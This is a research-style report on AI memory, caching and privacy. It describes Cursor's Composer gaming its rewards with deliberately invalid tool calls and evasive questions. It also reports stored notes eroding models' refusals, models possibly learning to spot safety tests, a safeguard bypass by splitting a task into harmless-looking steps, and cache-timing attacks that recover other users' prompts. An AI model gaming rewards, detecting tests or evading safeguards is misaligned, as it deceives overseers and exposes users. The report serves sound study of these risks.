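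### Shorter episodes, split tasks and redaction

Ending episodes sooner protects facts that take a long time to emerge, but does little to protect those that a few messages reveal. In the earlier example of 40 yes-or-no facts, where each query reveals two at random, a tool that resets after 20 queries can still learn roughly 26 of them. Resetting after five queries cuts this to about nine, and resetting after every query cuts it to two. An operator who shortens episodes from a year to a month may gain very little. Operators should also limit the number of messages or tokens in each episode, since an agent can read an entire inbox in an afternoon, and should not carry summaries from one episode to the next.

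Splitting a task can work better than shortening it if each part needs different facts. Suppose the 40 facts divide evenly among ten parts of the house, and a query about one part reveals nothing about the others. Ten separate solvers with 20 queries each would get at most four facts each. If the operator assigned the queries at random instead, each solver could get about 26. But the parts have to be coordinated, since a step-free shower must connect to a corridor wide enough for a wheelchair, and whatever coordinates them gets most of the facts the split was meant to separate. The coordinator could run on the woman's own computer and send only the parts to the operator's models. But if the parts all arrive under one account number, the operator can put them back together.

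Splitting a task also makes misuse harder to notice, because a solver that sees only one part cannot tell what the rest is for. Lermen and colleagues describe how a researcher named Li got past a model's safeguards by dividing the re-identification of interviewed scientists into steps that each looked harmless.

The third remedy is to remove personal details before the solver reads them. Deleting only names and other direct identifiers is not enough. Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, removed names, account handles and links from summaries of their activity, and gave the results to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 users (67%) and was right in 90% of the cases where it named someone, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Users who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to identify than most people, but the agent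 worked from details that ordinary redaction leaves in, such as employers, interests and places.

Redaction can go much further when the task has a precise specification, like the one Drexler's design generators would receive for the ramp. That specification can omit that the ramp is for the woman's father and that he has just come home from hospital. A letter asking her landlord for permission to build the ramp is harder to redact, because the reason is part of the request. Leaving out details the task does not need is safer than telling the model to keep them confidential, because such instructions can leak a lot of information.

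Mireshghallah and Li count this kind of data minimisation on the user's own device among the technical measures that already work. The location matters because a filter on the operator's server can keep the father's hospital stay from the solver, but not from the operator.

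## Tests of prompt caches shared between users

A filter on the woman's device limits what she sends, but the service may still reuse its work on her query to answer other customers faster. A prompt cache that customers share can therefore reveal to one of them what another has asked, even if the service keeps no memories and resets the model after every episode.

### Why a familiar opening runs faster

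Before a language model can write the first word of an answer, it has to compute keys and values for every token of the prompt. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same text have the same keys and values up to the first difference. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with translation requests. "Help me translate this sentence into English" can reuse nearly all the work done for "Help me translate this sentence into French", but "Translate this sentence into English" can reuse none of it because its first word is different.

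*Prefix caching* stores these keys and values so that the server can skip the work next time. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes the usual method:

1. The server cuts the prompt into blocks of a fixed length and calculates a fingerprint for the first one.
2. It calculates each later fingerprint from the block's text and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint identifies the whole prompt up to that point.
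3. It looks up the fingerprints in order and reuses the stored keys and values until it reaches one that is missing.
4. It computes the rest of the prompt in the ordinary way and stores the results.

Suppose the design tool puts 2,000 tokens of its own instructions before every query, and two queries open with the same 40 tokens. The prompts then share 2,040 tokens. With blocks of 16 tokens, that makes 127 complete blocks, so the server can skip the first 2,032 tokens of the second prompt. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured the time saved with an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor as 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096.

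These fingerprints depend only on the text, so every customer benefits from the stored instructions. But somebody who sends the opening of the woman's query and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another customer recently sent the same text. The words of the reply do not reveal this, because the stored keys and values are the same ones the model would have computed without the cache. In terms of the proof for resets, the cache is part of the carried state S, and an outsider learns about it from the timing of the reply.

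### Audits of commercial services

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported shared caches at several popular services, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They timed each provider's responses to new prompts and to prompts that began the same way as an earlier request. Their null hypothesis was that both sets of times came from the same distribution, as they would without a cache. They rejected it only if a difference as large as the one they observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

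The test compares how quickly responses to repeated openings and responses to new prompts arrive. For each possible time, it calculates the share of each set that has arrived, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 250 responses in each set, the gap has to exceed about 27 percentage points to indicate caching. For example, the test would detect caching if 70% of responses to repeated openings arrived within half a second, compared with 40% of responses to new prompts.

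Gu and colleagues varied who sent the earlier request to find out how widely each provider shared its cache. They distinguished reuse by the same user, by other users in the same organisation, and by any customer, which they called global sharing. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those, including OpenAI, had global sharing. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes. Some of the nine providers where they detected no caching may also have had caches, since the strict threshold would miss small or irregular time savings.

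According to *From Models to Services* (2026), Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timings that one of OpenAI's embedding models processes text in one direction only. If its processing of earlier text depended on later text, it could not have reused the work on an opening shared by different prompts.

According to Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, most providers have since separated the caches of different accounts or organisations. This protection can fail when customers reach a provider through an intermediary. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested three providers directly and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, normally under its own account:

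| Provider | Separate accounts with the provider | Separate OpenRouter accounts | OpenRouter with each user's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Sharing in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing detected from timing | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

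The providers' own separation worked, but they saw all of OpenRouter's users as one customer.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a larger audit of OpenRouter from the summer of 2026. They relied mainly on the number of cached tokens that providers report with each response, which reveals a match without the need to time responses. They listed 28 closed models from OpenRouter's weekly rankings. For 12 of these, with 33.7% of the list's token volume, one account could reuse text that another had sent. One model showed no sharing, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four remained untested. They used a single pair of accounts, so the results do not show what share of ordinary requests is exposed.

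They also tested three unnamed providers directly. Two kept separate caches for different customers or workspaces. At the third, two teams seemed to share a cache when they used the same conversation identifier, but the experiment did not vary the identifier to confirm this.

The woman's design tool may be an intermediary of the same kind. If it runs on a provider's model under one account, the provider treats the woman and her neighbour as one customer, and they share any cache restricted to that account. The tool's operator may be unable to give each of them a separate compartment at the provider, because the number of compartments is limited. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so an operator with 101 customers has to put at least two of them in the same workspace or find another way to separate their caches.

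### From recognising a prompt to reconstructing it

These audits tested whether one account could recognise a prompt that another had sent. Reconstructing an unknown prompt is harder, but researchers have done it on their own servers. Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 13B with SGLang, open-source server software that gave priority to requests whose openings matched cached text, so the order of the replies revealed a match. They recovered all or part of a user's input an average of 99% of the time when they knew the template around it, and recovered the template 98% of the time when they knew the input. With no background knowledge, they succeeded 95% of the time. In one case, learning a user's gender, age, weight and height took 60 requests in total.

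Reconstruction takes so few requests because a prompt can be guessed one piece at a time. In the earlier example, the woman's door height, garden depth and snow zone had 72,000 possible combinations. If each value could be checked separately, there would be at most 198 to try. Large cache blocks make this harder because the server registers a match only when a whole block is identical.

Commercial services also proved harder to attack than test servers. Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts from them. Each additional matching token saves very little time, and every guess enters the cache itself, so a wrong guess can look right when somebody repeats it. Sun and colleagues did recover a secret through one commercial intermediary, but under favourable conditions. The secret was a sequence of eight words from their own second account, and they knew the four possibilities for each word.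 It held 16 bits of information, about as much as the three facts about the woman's house. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. They found no commercial service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

Recognising a cached text can be revealing even when the text is public. Many AI tools look up documents and put them in the prompt, so a cached passage shows that somebody recently asked about its subject. For the design tool, the passage might be a building rule about stairlifts. Sun and Xiao tested whether they could identify such passages, using a standard document-search tool and 48 Wikipedia articles. When they knew the moment a user asked a question, they could tell which of four passages the tool had retrieved first in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

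### Semantic caches

A *semantic cache* stores finished answers. When a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Song and colleagues give the example of two differently worded requests for a comedy film. They cite tests in which OpenAI's service was 2 to 10 times faster when GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, found a match.

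Unlike a prompt cache, a semantic cache can pass content from one user to another. Suppose the woman asks how to fit a ramp into a front garden 6.5 metres deep, and a neighbour later asks how to fit one into a small front garden. A semantic cache that treated the questions as equivalent would give the neighbour the answer written for the woman, including her measurements. Resetting the model would not prevent this, because the cache returns the stored answer without running the model.

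Semantic caches also leak information through timing. Song and colleagues tried to tell whether another user had asked about a given subject. With GPTCache's default settings, they distinguished matches from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one attempt and 95.4% after five, with false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 5.6%. They suggest removing personal details from a question before comparing it with stored ones, which added about 4% to processing time in preliminary tests. Like other redaction, this can miss details that identify someone.

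### How much a cache accumulates

Prompt caches lose most of their contents quickly. Sun and Xiao found that providers say they keep entries for between five minutes and 24 hours, and a server may discard them sooner if it needs the memory. Wu and colleagues estimate that keys and values take up roughly a megabyte per token. In one experiment in *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) had 15.7 gigabytes left for the cache after loading a 13-billion-parameter model. At a megabyte per token, that cache would hold about 15,700 tokens, or 14 of the woman's 200 queries with their replies. Caches that a customer creates deliberately can last longer, up to 30 days on Google's Vertex AI.

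A prompt cache is also much safer than a memory store in that a cached entry, while it lasts, gives the model no extra information about the woman. The server uses the entry only when a new prompt begins with the same text, so the model never combines her ramp query with her shower query unless both are in the current context.

An outsider, however, can keep a record of what the cache reveals, and that record could grow for months even if the cache never held more than a day of queries. Song and colleagues warn that an attacker could monitor requests over time to work out private attributes. Expiry can help the attacker, because a match then shows that the request was recent. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* adds that the rules for discarding entries can reveal how recently and how often people used a prompt.

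This is still a slow way to build a profile. Each check answers a yes-or-no question, so it provides at most one bit, and the outsider has to guess the text first. A match shows only that somebody who shares the cache sent the text. Among 10,000 customers, many people could have sent a query about a wheelchair ramp, but in an architect's office where four people share a cache, someone whose check matched a colleague's letter about a stairlift would have only three possible senders to consider.

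### The cost of keeping customers apart

Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak between customers, provided the server keeps the caches separate for every read and write. But the server then has to repeat work when different customers send the same text. In one collection of ChatGPT conversations, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found a reuse rate of 25% between users and 7% within each user's own requests. Separate caches increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

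An operator can avoid most of the added cost of separate caches by sharing only the instructions it wrote itself. Sun and colleagues modelled this with 5,713 requests that followed long public instructions for AI agents. Fully separate caches cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as one shared cache. Sharing the public instructions and separating everything after them cost only 1.7% to 2.5% more than one shared cache. The shared part has to stop at the end of a block, or the last shared block would contain some private text. Documents that the tool looks up for a customer also belong in the private part, even if anyone can read them.

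This works only if the server can identify which customer sent each request. The open-source server software vLLM accepts a label for this, but none of the commercial providers that Sun and colleagues examined offered developers an equivalent with a security guarantee. NVIDIA instead advises developers to put a unique session identifier near the start of each prompt, so that no two sessions have the same opening. But even a short identifier can worsen a model's performance. In one set of tasks on local models, two kinds of marker reduced successes from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, although a small trial with a commercial model found no such effect.

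Other defences keep more of the cache shared by judging which text is risky. Both SafeKV, proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, and *CachePrune* (2026) share only text that they classify as harmless. When Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV, it missed statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Their own system, CacheSolidarity (cited by other researchers as PrefixWall), lets a second customer reuse someone else's cached text once, then prevents other customers from continuing past that point, without interpreting the text. In simulations with ten users, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. By the team's count, each system left 3% to 4% of prompts with private details unprotected.

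Sun and Xiao found a more serious weakness in CacheSolidarity. They measured an attacker's *advantage*, which is the chance of reporting that a text is cached when it is, minus the chance of reporting this when it is not. Because the system allows the first reuse, a correct first guess gave an advantage of about 0.98. The marks it uses to block later reuse were almost as easy to detect. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that disguises response times once it detects somebody trying many variations of a text. This system seems to have the same weakness, since an attacker who guesses correctly the first time does not need to try variations.

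Disguising every response time does not solve the problem either. A server handles requests in a queue, so when it skips work on one, those waiting behind it finish sooner too. An outsider can detect these shorter waits even if the server holds back the reply that reused the cached text. Pennas and colleagues had found that heavy traffic hides the difference in a single reply. Sun and Xiao observed the queue instead and achieved an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more on a server at up to half its capacity. To bring the advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to add random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to every response, about 9 to 16 times the time saved.

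They also proved that no disguise can preserve the full benefit for customers. Customers see only their own replies, response times and bills. If sharing improves any of these, the improvement is evidence that someone else has sent the text. For customers within ordinary usage limits, the average gain is at most the product of three numbers: the range of possible outcomes, the number of other accounts that have sent the text, and the permitted advantage. Suppose the first word of an answer always arrives within one second, five other accounts have sent the text, and the operator permits an advantage of 0.01. Sharing can then save a customer at most 1 × 5 × 0.01 seconds, or 50 milliseconds, on average. If there is no leakage, customers gain nothing, although the operator may still save some computing.

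An operator could also stop caching prompts, as Meta has done with persistent KV caches in a service designed to retain nothing. The server would then have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new message. Song and colleagues cite figures for Claude in which caching cut costs by up to 90% and delays by up to 85% for long prompts. A separate cache would give the woman most of that benefit without exposing her queries to other customers. The only added protection from switching caching off is that her keys and values do not stay on the operator's servers after each request.

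## Experiments on what a system loses by forgetting

Emptying a memory store can make a system give wrong answers, whereas emptying a prompt cache only slows it down. A system that starts every episode from the same state will repeat its mistakes, including many that have nothing to do with the user. If a building inspector rejects a landing that a design tool drew, the tool will draw the same landing for the next customer unless the correction carries over to later episodes.

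### Lessons from earlier tasks

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured what such corrections are worth. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, an agent talked to a customer played by another model, searched about 700 policy documents for the rules, and succeeded if it left the bank's database in the correct state. It attempted every task four times. Its weights never changed, but in some runs it wrote notes after each attempt and could search them later. One version learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct actions after each failure. The percentages are average success rates over the four attempts:

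| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Notes based on success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Notes based on corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Each model benefited from the other's notes. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, because Claude had solved many more of the tasks while writing them.

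The gains came from repeating tasks. On the first attempt, agents with notes did about as well as agents without them, even though the store was already collecting lessons from other tasks. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. The experiment shows what memory adds when a situation recurs, but not whether it helps in new situations. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once.

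In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM tested models in AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications such as email, payments and shopping. Each model reviewed its own attempts at practice tasks, wrote short lessons and merged near-duplicates into guidelines. It then attempted 168 new tasks with some or all of the guidelines in its context.

The best amount of memory depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without guidelines, 82.7% with a summary of 12, and 89.3% with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task. The researchers chose that last setting by comparing results on the test tasks, which may have slightly inflated its score. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its guidelines.

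Memory can also make an agent worse. In the IBM experiments, one guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20 when it was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. The guideline had looked reliable because many attempts had produced it. *AdMem* (2026) reports that an agent given procedures from its past successes did worse than one without memory in seven of eight areas, though each result came from a single run.

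Rare lessons seem to account for much of the benefit. Of DeepSeek's 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson. Without those, the success rate was 85.7%, and six fewer tasks succeeded than with the full set. That difference is barely larger than the five or so tasks that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise. A second experiment, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash in a different agent, gave a clearer result. All 164 guidelines raised the success rate from 87.8% to 93.2%, while the 29 that came from at least three lessons raised it only to 88.4%.

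Waiting to use a lesson until several unconnected customers have supplied it, as an operator could do with Drexler's catalogue, might therefore lose much of the benefit of memory. The lessons studied came from simulated tasks rather than separate customers, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

### Task knowledge and user knowledge

A solver meant to know little about people can forget its users without losing much if the gains from memory come from knowing how to do the work. The notes stored in both experiments were mostly about how to do the work. In the bank experiment, each main note was a rule for what to do or avoid in a certain situation. The agent had instructions not to save names or account numbers and to use placeholders for customers' details, much like the blanks in Drexler's catalogue of designs.

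The notes still contained some information about customers. Each rule had to describe the customer's goal and what the customer had insisted on or accepted, so a rule based on an unusual request could point to the person who made it. An example from IBM's business software looks safer because the lesson reveals almost nothing about the employee it came from. After that employee's expense claim ran into trouble over an image format, the agent learned to convert receipts in that format before submitting them, and it later did this for a colleague.

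Neither team measured how much of the gain depended on knowledge of users, but two other studies did separate it from task knowledge. In tests of the memory system MixUA, Wang and colleagues gave five invented users tasks such as programming and editing spreadsheets. Each user also had preferences about the format of a summary document, which they stated only in the first round. The researchers scored task success and preferences separately:

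| Memory | Gain in task success | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One store shared by everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| A separate store for each user and agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| MixUA, four versions | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 80% to 90% |

The researchers then froze the stores and tested agents on 20 new tasks with the wrong user's notes. Task success stayed about the same, but the share of preferences followed fell from 76–95% with the right user's notes to 21–33%. For work like this, a system can learn from all users' tasks without remembering who each user is. Task success was not fully independent of remembering preferences, however, because restating a user's preferences with no other memory raised it by 3.1 to 5.0 points, even though the tests of success ignored those preferences.

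The balance is different when the task is to satisfy a particular person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* compared several kinds of memory on three sets of tasks. Averaged over its four models, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | No memory | User's preferences | Plus lessons from the user's own tasks | Plus lessons from other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating websites | 36.0 | not applicable | 43.3 | 46.5 |
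| Deliveries, shops and travel | 7.1 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Writing code to a user's rules | 1.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 68.6 |

Knowledge of the user accounted for 87% of the total gain on the service tasks and 94% on the coding tasks. On the website tasks, which included no personal preferences, lessons about the task accounted for the whole gain. These proportions partly reflect the choice of tests, since a system cannot follow a user's coding rules without knowing them. The researchers always added preferences before lessons, so the results do not show how much lessons alone would help on the service and coding tasks.

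Smaller results also suggest that user knowledge matters most for personal choices. In *HGP* (2026), removing the stored user profile lowered a score for personalised selection by 9.87 points, while removing stored procedures lowered it by 2.48. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found that agents that learned preferences over 20 sessions performed about as well as agents that were given them outright, and sometimes better. The learning agents' notes also recorded when each preference applied, so the most useful memory of a user may also reveal the most about them.

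In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, agents that could also see other users' preferences had lower average success on the service tasks with all four models. They sometimes applied another user's preferences, even though each preference was labeled with its owner in the notes and the instructions prohibited this.

The woman's design tool does both kinds of work. Designing a folding ramp and draining the landing requires engineering knowledge, which the tool could learn from thousands of customers. Choosing a kitchen she will like requires knowledge of her, which need not be stored on the server. When Wang and colleagues restated each user's preferences in the prompt, agents followed 99% of them, more than with any memory. Software on her own computer could do the same, sending only the preferences each query needs. None of these studies tested a solver that received only technical specifications,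 or measured how many bits about real users its lessons contained.

### Safety tests that stay valid

A fixed starting state also lets people test the same system that customers will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it. The results remain valid until the next update, but if the weights change after every conversation, they describe an earlier version of the model.

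The essay gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with a cyberattack. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually learn to give in whenever someone objects, even though nobody attacked it. It could also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Continuous testing would not fully solve this, because the assistant could learn from the tests too. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it must be retested, and logging what it learns. These are arguments rather than experimental results, and the essay says that leading models do not yet learn this way on a large scale. In a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan also warned that many evaluation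 and alignment techniques assume a single unchanging model.

By this argument, a design tool that is retrained monthly can still have valid safety tests if the operator tests each version before releasing it, unlike a tool whose weights change after every accepted design.

The Oxford essay distinguishes changing weights from adding stored notes, partly because an operator can delete a harmful note. But adding notes can also make earlier safety tests out of date. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 after giving them notes from harmless tasks only. With their weights unchanged, all seven carried out more harmful requests on each of three tests. GPT-4o's rate on one test rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%,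 so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the longer context.

The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Giving agents more notes at a time made them less safe. Adding notes about refusals reduced the problem but also led agents to refuse harmless requests. In an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45% after it accumulated memory.

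This is a problem for any plan to keep task lessons and discard information about people. The notes Zhao and colleagues tested were task lessons, so removing all information about users from them would not have prevented the effect.

An operator can regain a fixed starting state by freezing the notes as well. It could collect lessons for a time, check them, test the model and notes together, and then start every episode from that combination. This would keep much of the measured benefit, because the IBM guidelines were fixed before the test tasks began and the models in the bank experiment used each other's notes without adding to them. As with monthly retraining, the starting state would still depend on earlier customers.

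Freezing shared lessons does not cover notes about individual users. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added facts about a user, such as age, occupation or disability, to the prompts of four models and asked questions with no single right answer. The models' stated reasoning changed by a medium to large amount, even when their final answers still looked plausible. Testing the design tool's safety without memories may therefore not show how it treats a woman whose notes mention a wheelchair, and nobody can test every customer's notes in advance.

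A fixed starting state does not guarantee identical answers either. Jayaram and colleagues ran DeepSeek repeatedly with the same configuration and settings meant to remove randomness. About 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, though the overall score barely changed. A reset therefore makes average behaviour easier to predict, but an engineer investigating one bad design may still be unable to reproduce it.

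### Whether changing the weights adds a useful memory

An operator might accept the loss of stable tests if updating the weights during use gave the system a reliable memory. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence for this in 24 papers and concluded that most had not shown that the model could use information later, when the original text was no longer in its context. Remembering what a user said requires this ability, but researchers often judge such updates by whether the model gets better at predicting nearby text.

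Song and colleagues also ran a direct test on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences containing made-up access codes and made one small update to an adapter after each sentence. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code in several ways. The updates made the correct codes more probable, but none of the models produced a correct code in any of its 48 answers.

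A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall on direct questions to 72.9%. But its success rate on unrelated questions, which tested whether the update had left other knowledge intact, fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. The same model answered all 48 questions when the sentence was kept in an external store and retrieved by search. That search was easy, though, and when the researchers added misleading notes with similar wording, the search never ranked the right note first.

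The test used a simple method of updating weights, and better methods may do more. It also covered isolated facts rather than skills learned from many users, for which the makers of the coding tool Cursor have measured gains from frequent retraining. But if the woman mentioned something only once, a small weight update could leave the operator with a trace of her data in the weights and a tool that still cannot answer when she asks about it.

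## What widely used AI services carry forward

The leading chatbot services remember individual users through stored notes and past chats, not by changing a model's weights after each conversation. The companies retrain their models separately, on data from many users. Most public information about both practices comes from the companies' own help pages and terms.

### From saved notes to a background profile

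OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a kind of notepad. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming* that this system forgot everything it had not written down and that its notes tended to go out of date.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called *dreaming*, which reads past chats and writes memories from them without the user asking. The system that followed in June 2026 no longer depends on the saved notes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it writes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

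In 2024, the woman adapting her house would probably have had to ask ChatGPT to remember the wheelchair. The newer system can combine details about the wheelchair, the cot and the falling budget from separate chats into one profile. It also updates entries, so an upcoming trip is later recorded as a past one. This keeps the profile accurate, but a fact can also remain in it long after she needs it there.

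OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT now loses much less between sessions. The Decoder reports that the 2024 system correctly answered 41.5% of questions about a user's facts, compared with 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the 2026 system. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. These tests measure usefulness, not leakage. In the experiments on memory stores, some systems leaked less partly because they failed to retrieve the relevant details, and better recall removes that protection.

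OpenAI cut the computing needed to offer dreaming to free users by about four-fifths, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would get it for the first time.

### What users can see, edit and switch off

ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of ChatGPT's memory of them, switch memory off, and open a list of sources under some answers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details and the list may not include everything that shaped an answer. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. There is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can use from past chats.

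If the woman selects "Don't mention this again" beside the mention of the wheelchair, ChatGPT should bring it up less, but the chat it came from remains. To remove the fact, she has to delete it from the summary and any saved notes, delete every chat and file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. OpenAI may then keep a log of deleted notes for up to 30 days. If she only switches memory off, her chats remain, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them if she switches it back on. Some limited uses of her information for safety continue either way.

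Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describe different choices:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the memory | Profile updated in the background, or a list of notes | List of topics, updated during chats | "Personalized insights" from saved chats |
| Sensitive information | May appear if the user shares it | Off by default | Gemini may use it |
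| When the user deletes a chat | Separate saved notes remain | Memories from the chat remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers |
| Chats that add nothing to memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats, or chats with memory off | Temporary chats |

Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. This is the strictest of the default settings, and it would probably keep the woman's medical history out of memory. Her preference for low worktops is harder to classify because it is an ordinary project detail that also points to somebody's health.

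Some organisations set a limit on how long Claude keeps chats, and that limit can also apply to memories. Anthropic deletes a memory entry once it has gone without an update for longer than the limit, and may delete parts of it sooner. Someone who keeps returning to the same project may keep refreshing its entry, so old details could outlast the limit. Deleting old parts separately would reduce this problem, to the extent that the system can tell which parts are old.

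Users can also move their memories between companies. Claude can import memories from other AI services and export its own. Google stores imported memories and chats with the user's other Gemini activity, and may train models on them. Someone who refused to let one company train on their chats could therefore make the same information available for training at another by moving it there.

### Cursor's retraining loops

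Retraining on user behaviour happens fastest in coding tools. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a system that handled more than 400 million requests a day and turned acceptances and rejections into rewards for reinforcement learning.

In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

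0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

This training method needs data from the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the rate at which programmers accepted them was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes and the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

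At 400 million requests a day, a cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Each acceptance or rejection provides at most one bit of information, so the rewards in one cycle contain no more than about 33 million bits. The code and suggestions associated with those rewards can add far more, as with accepted designs.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

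1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts all the model's weights.
3. It tests the new version for signs that it has become worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

This takes about five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. These gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

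The loop also taught Composer ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. The second habit resembles the feedback loops described earlier, in which a model raised its ratings by changing how users responded.

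Testing every release partly addresses the concern that frequent updates make safety tests outdated. But the tests described in the post measure drops in performance, so they would not reveal whether the new weights contained a customer's code. Frequent releases also use up a privacy budget quickly. At one version every five hours, Cursor would reach 1,000 versions in about seven months, compared with 19 years for weekly retraining.

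Neither post mentions adding noise for privacy, gives a retention period for the data, or explains which customers or privacy settings the loops exclude. An operator using this method might not need to keep interactions for long, because data from old versions is less useful for the next update. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations. Separate versions would keep one company's habits out of another's model, but each employee would supply a larger share of the training data, which made people easier to detect in the user-inference experiments.

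### Training and retention at three companies

Chatbot companies usually let individual users opt out of having their chats used for training, while training is often off by default for business accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their new and resumed chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as a choice that existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described the change as a move from training only with permission to training unless the user objects.

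The change also extended Anthropic's data retention period from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. For the woman with the design tool, that raises the number of stored queries from about 16 to 1,000. Anthropic removes the link to her account before using the chats, but details in the conversations could still identify her, and her writing style might connect one conversation with another.

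According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user turns off the setting that allows training on their chats, Anthropic excludes both old and new chats from future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in any training run under way.

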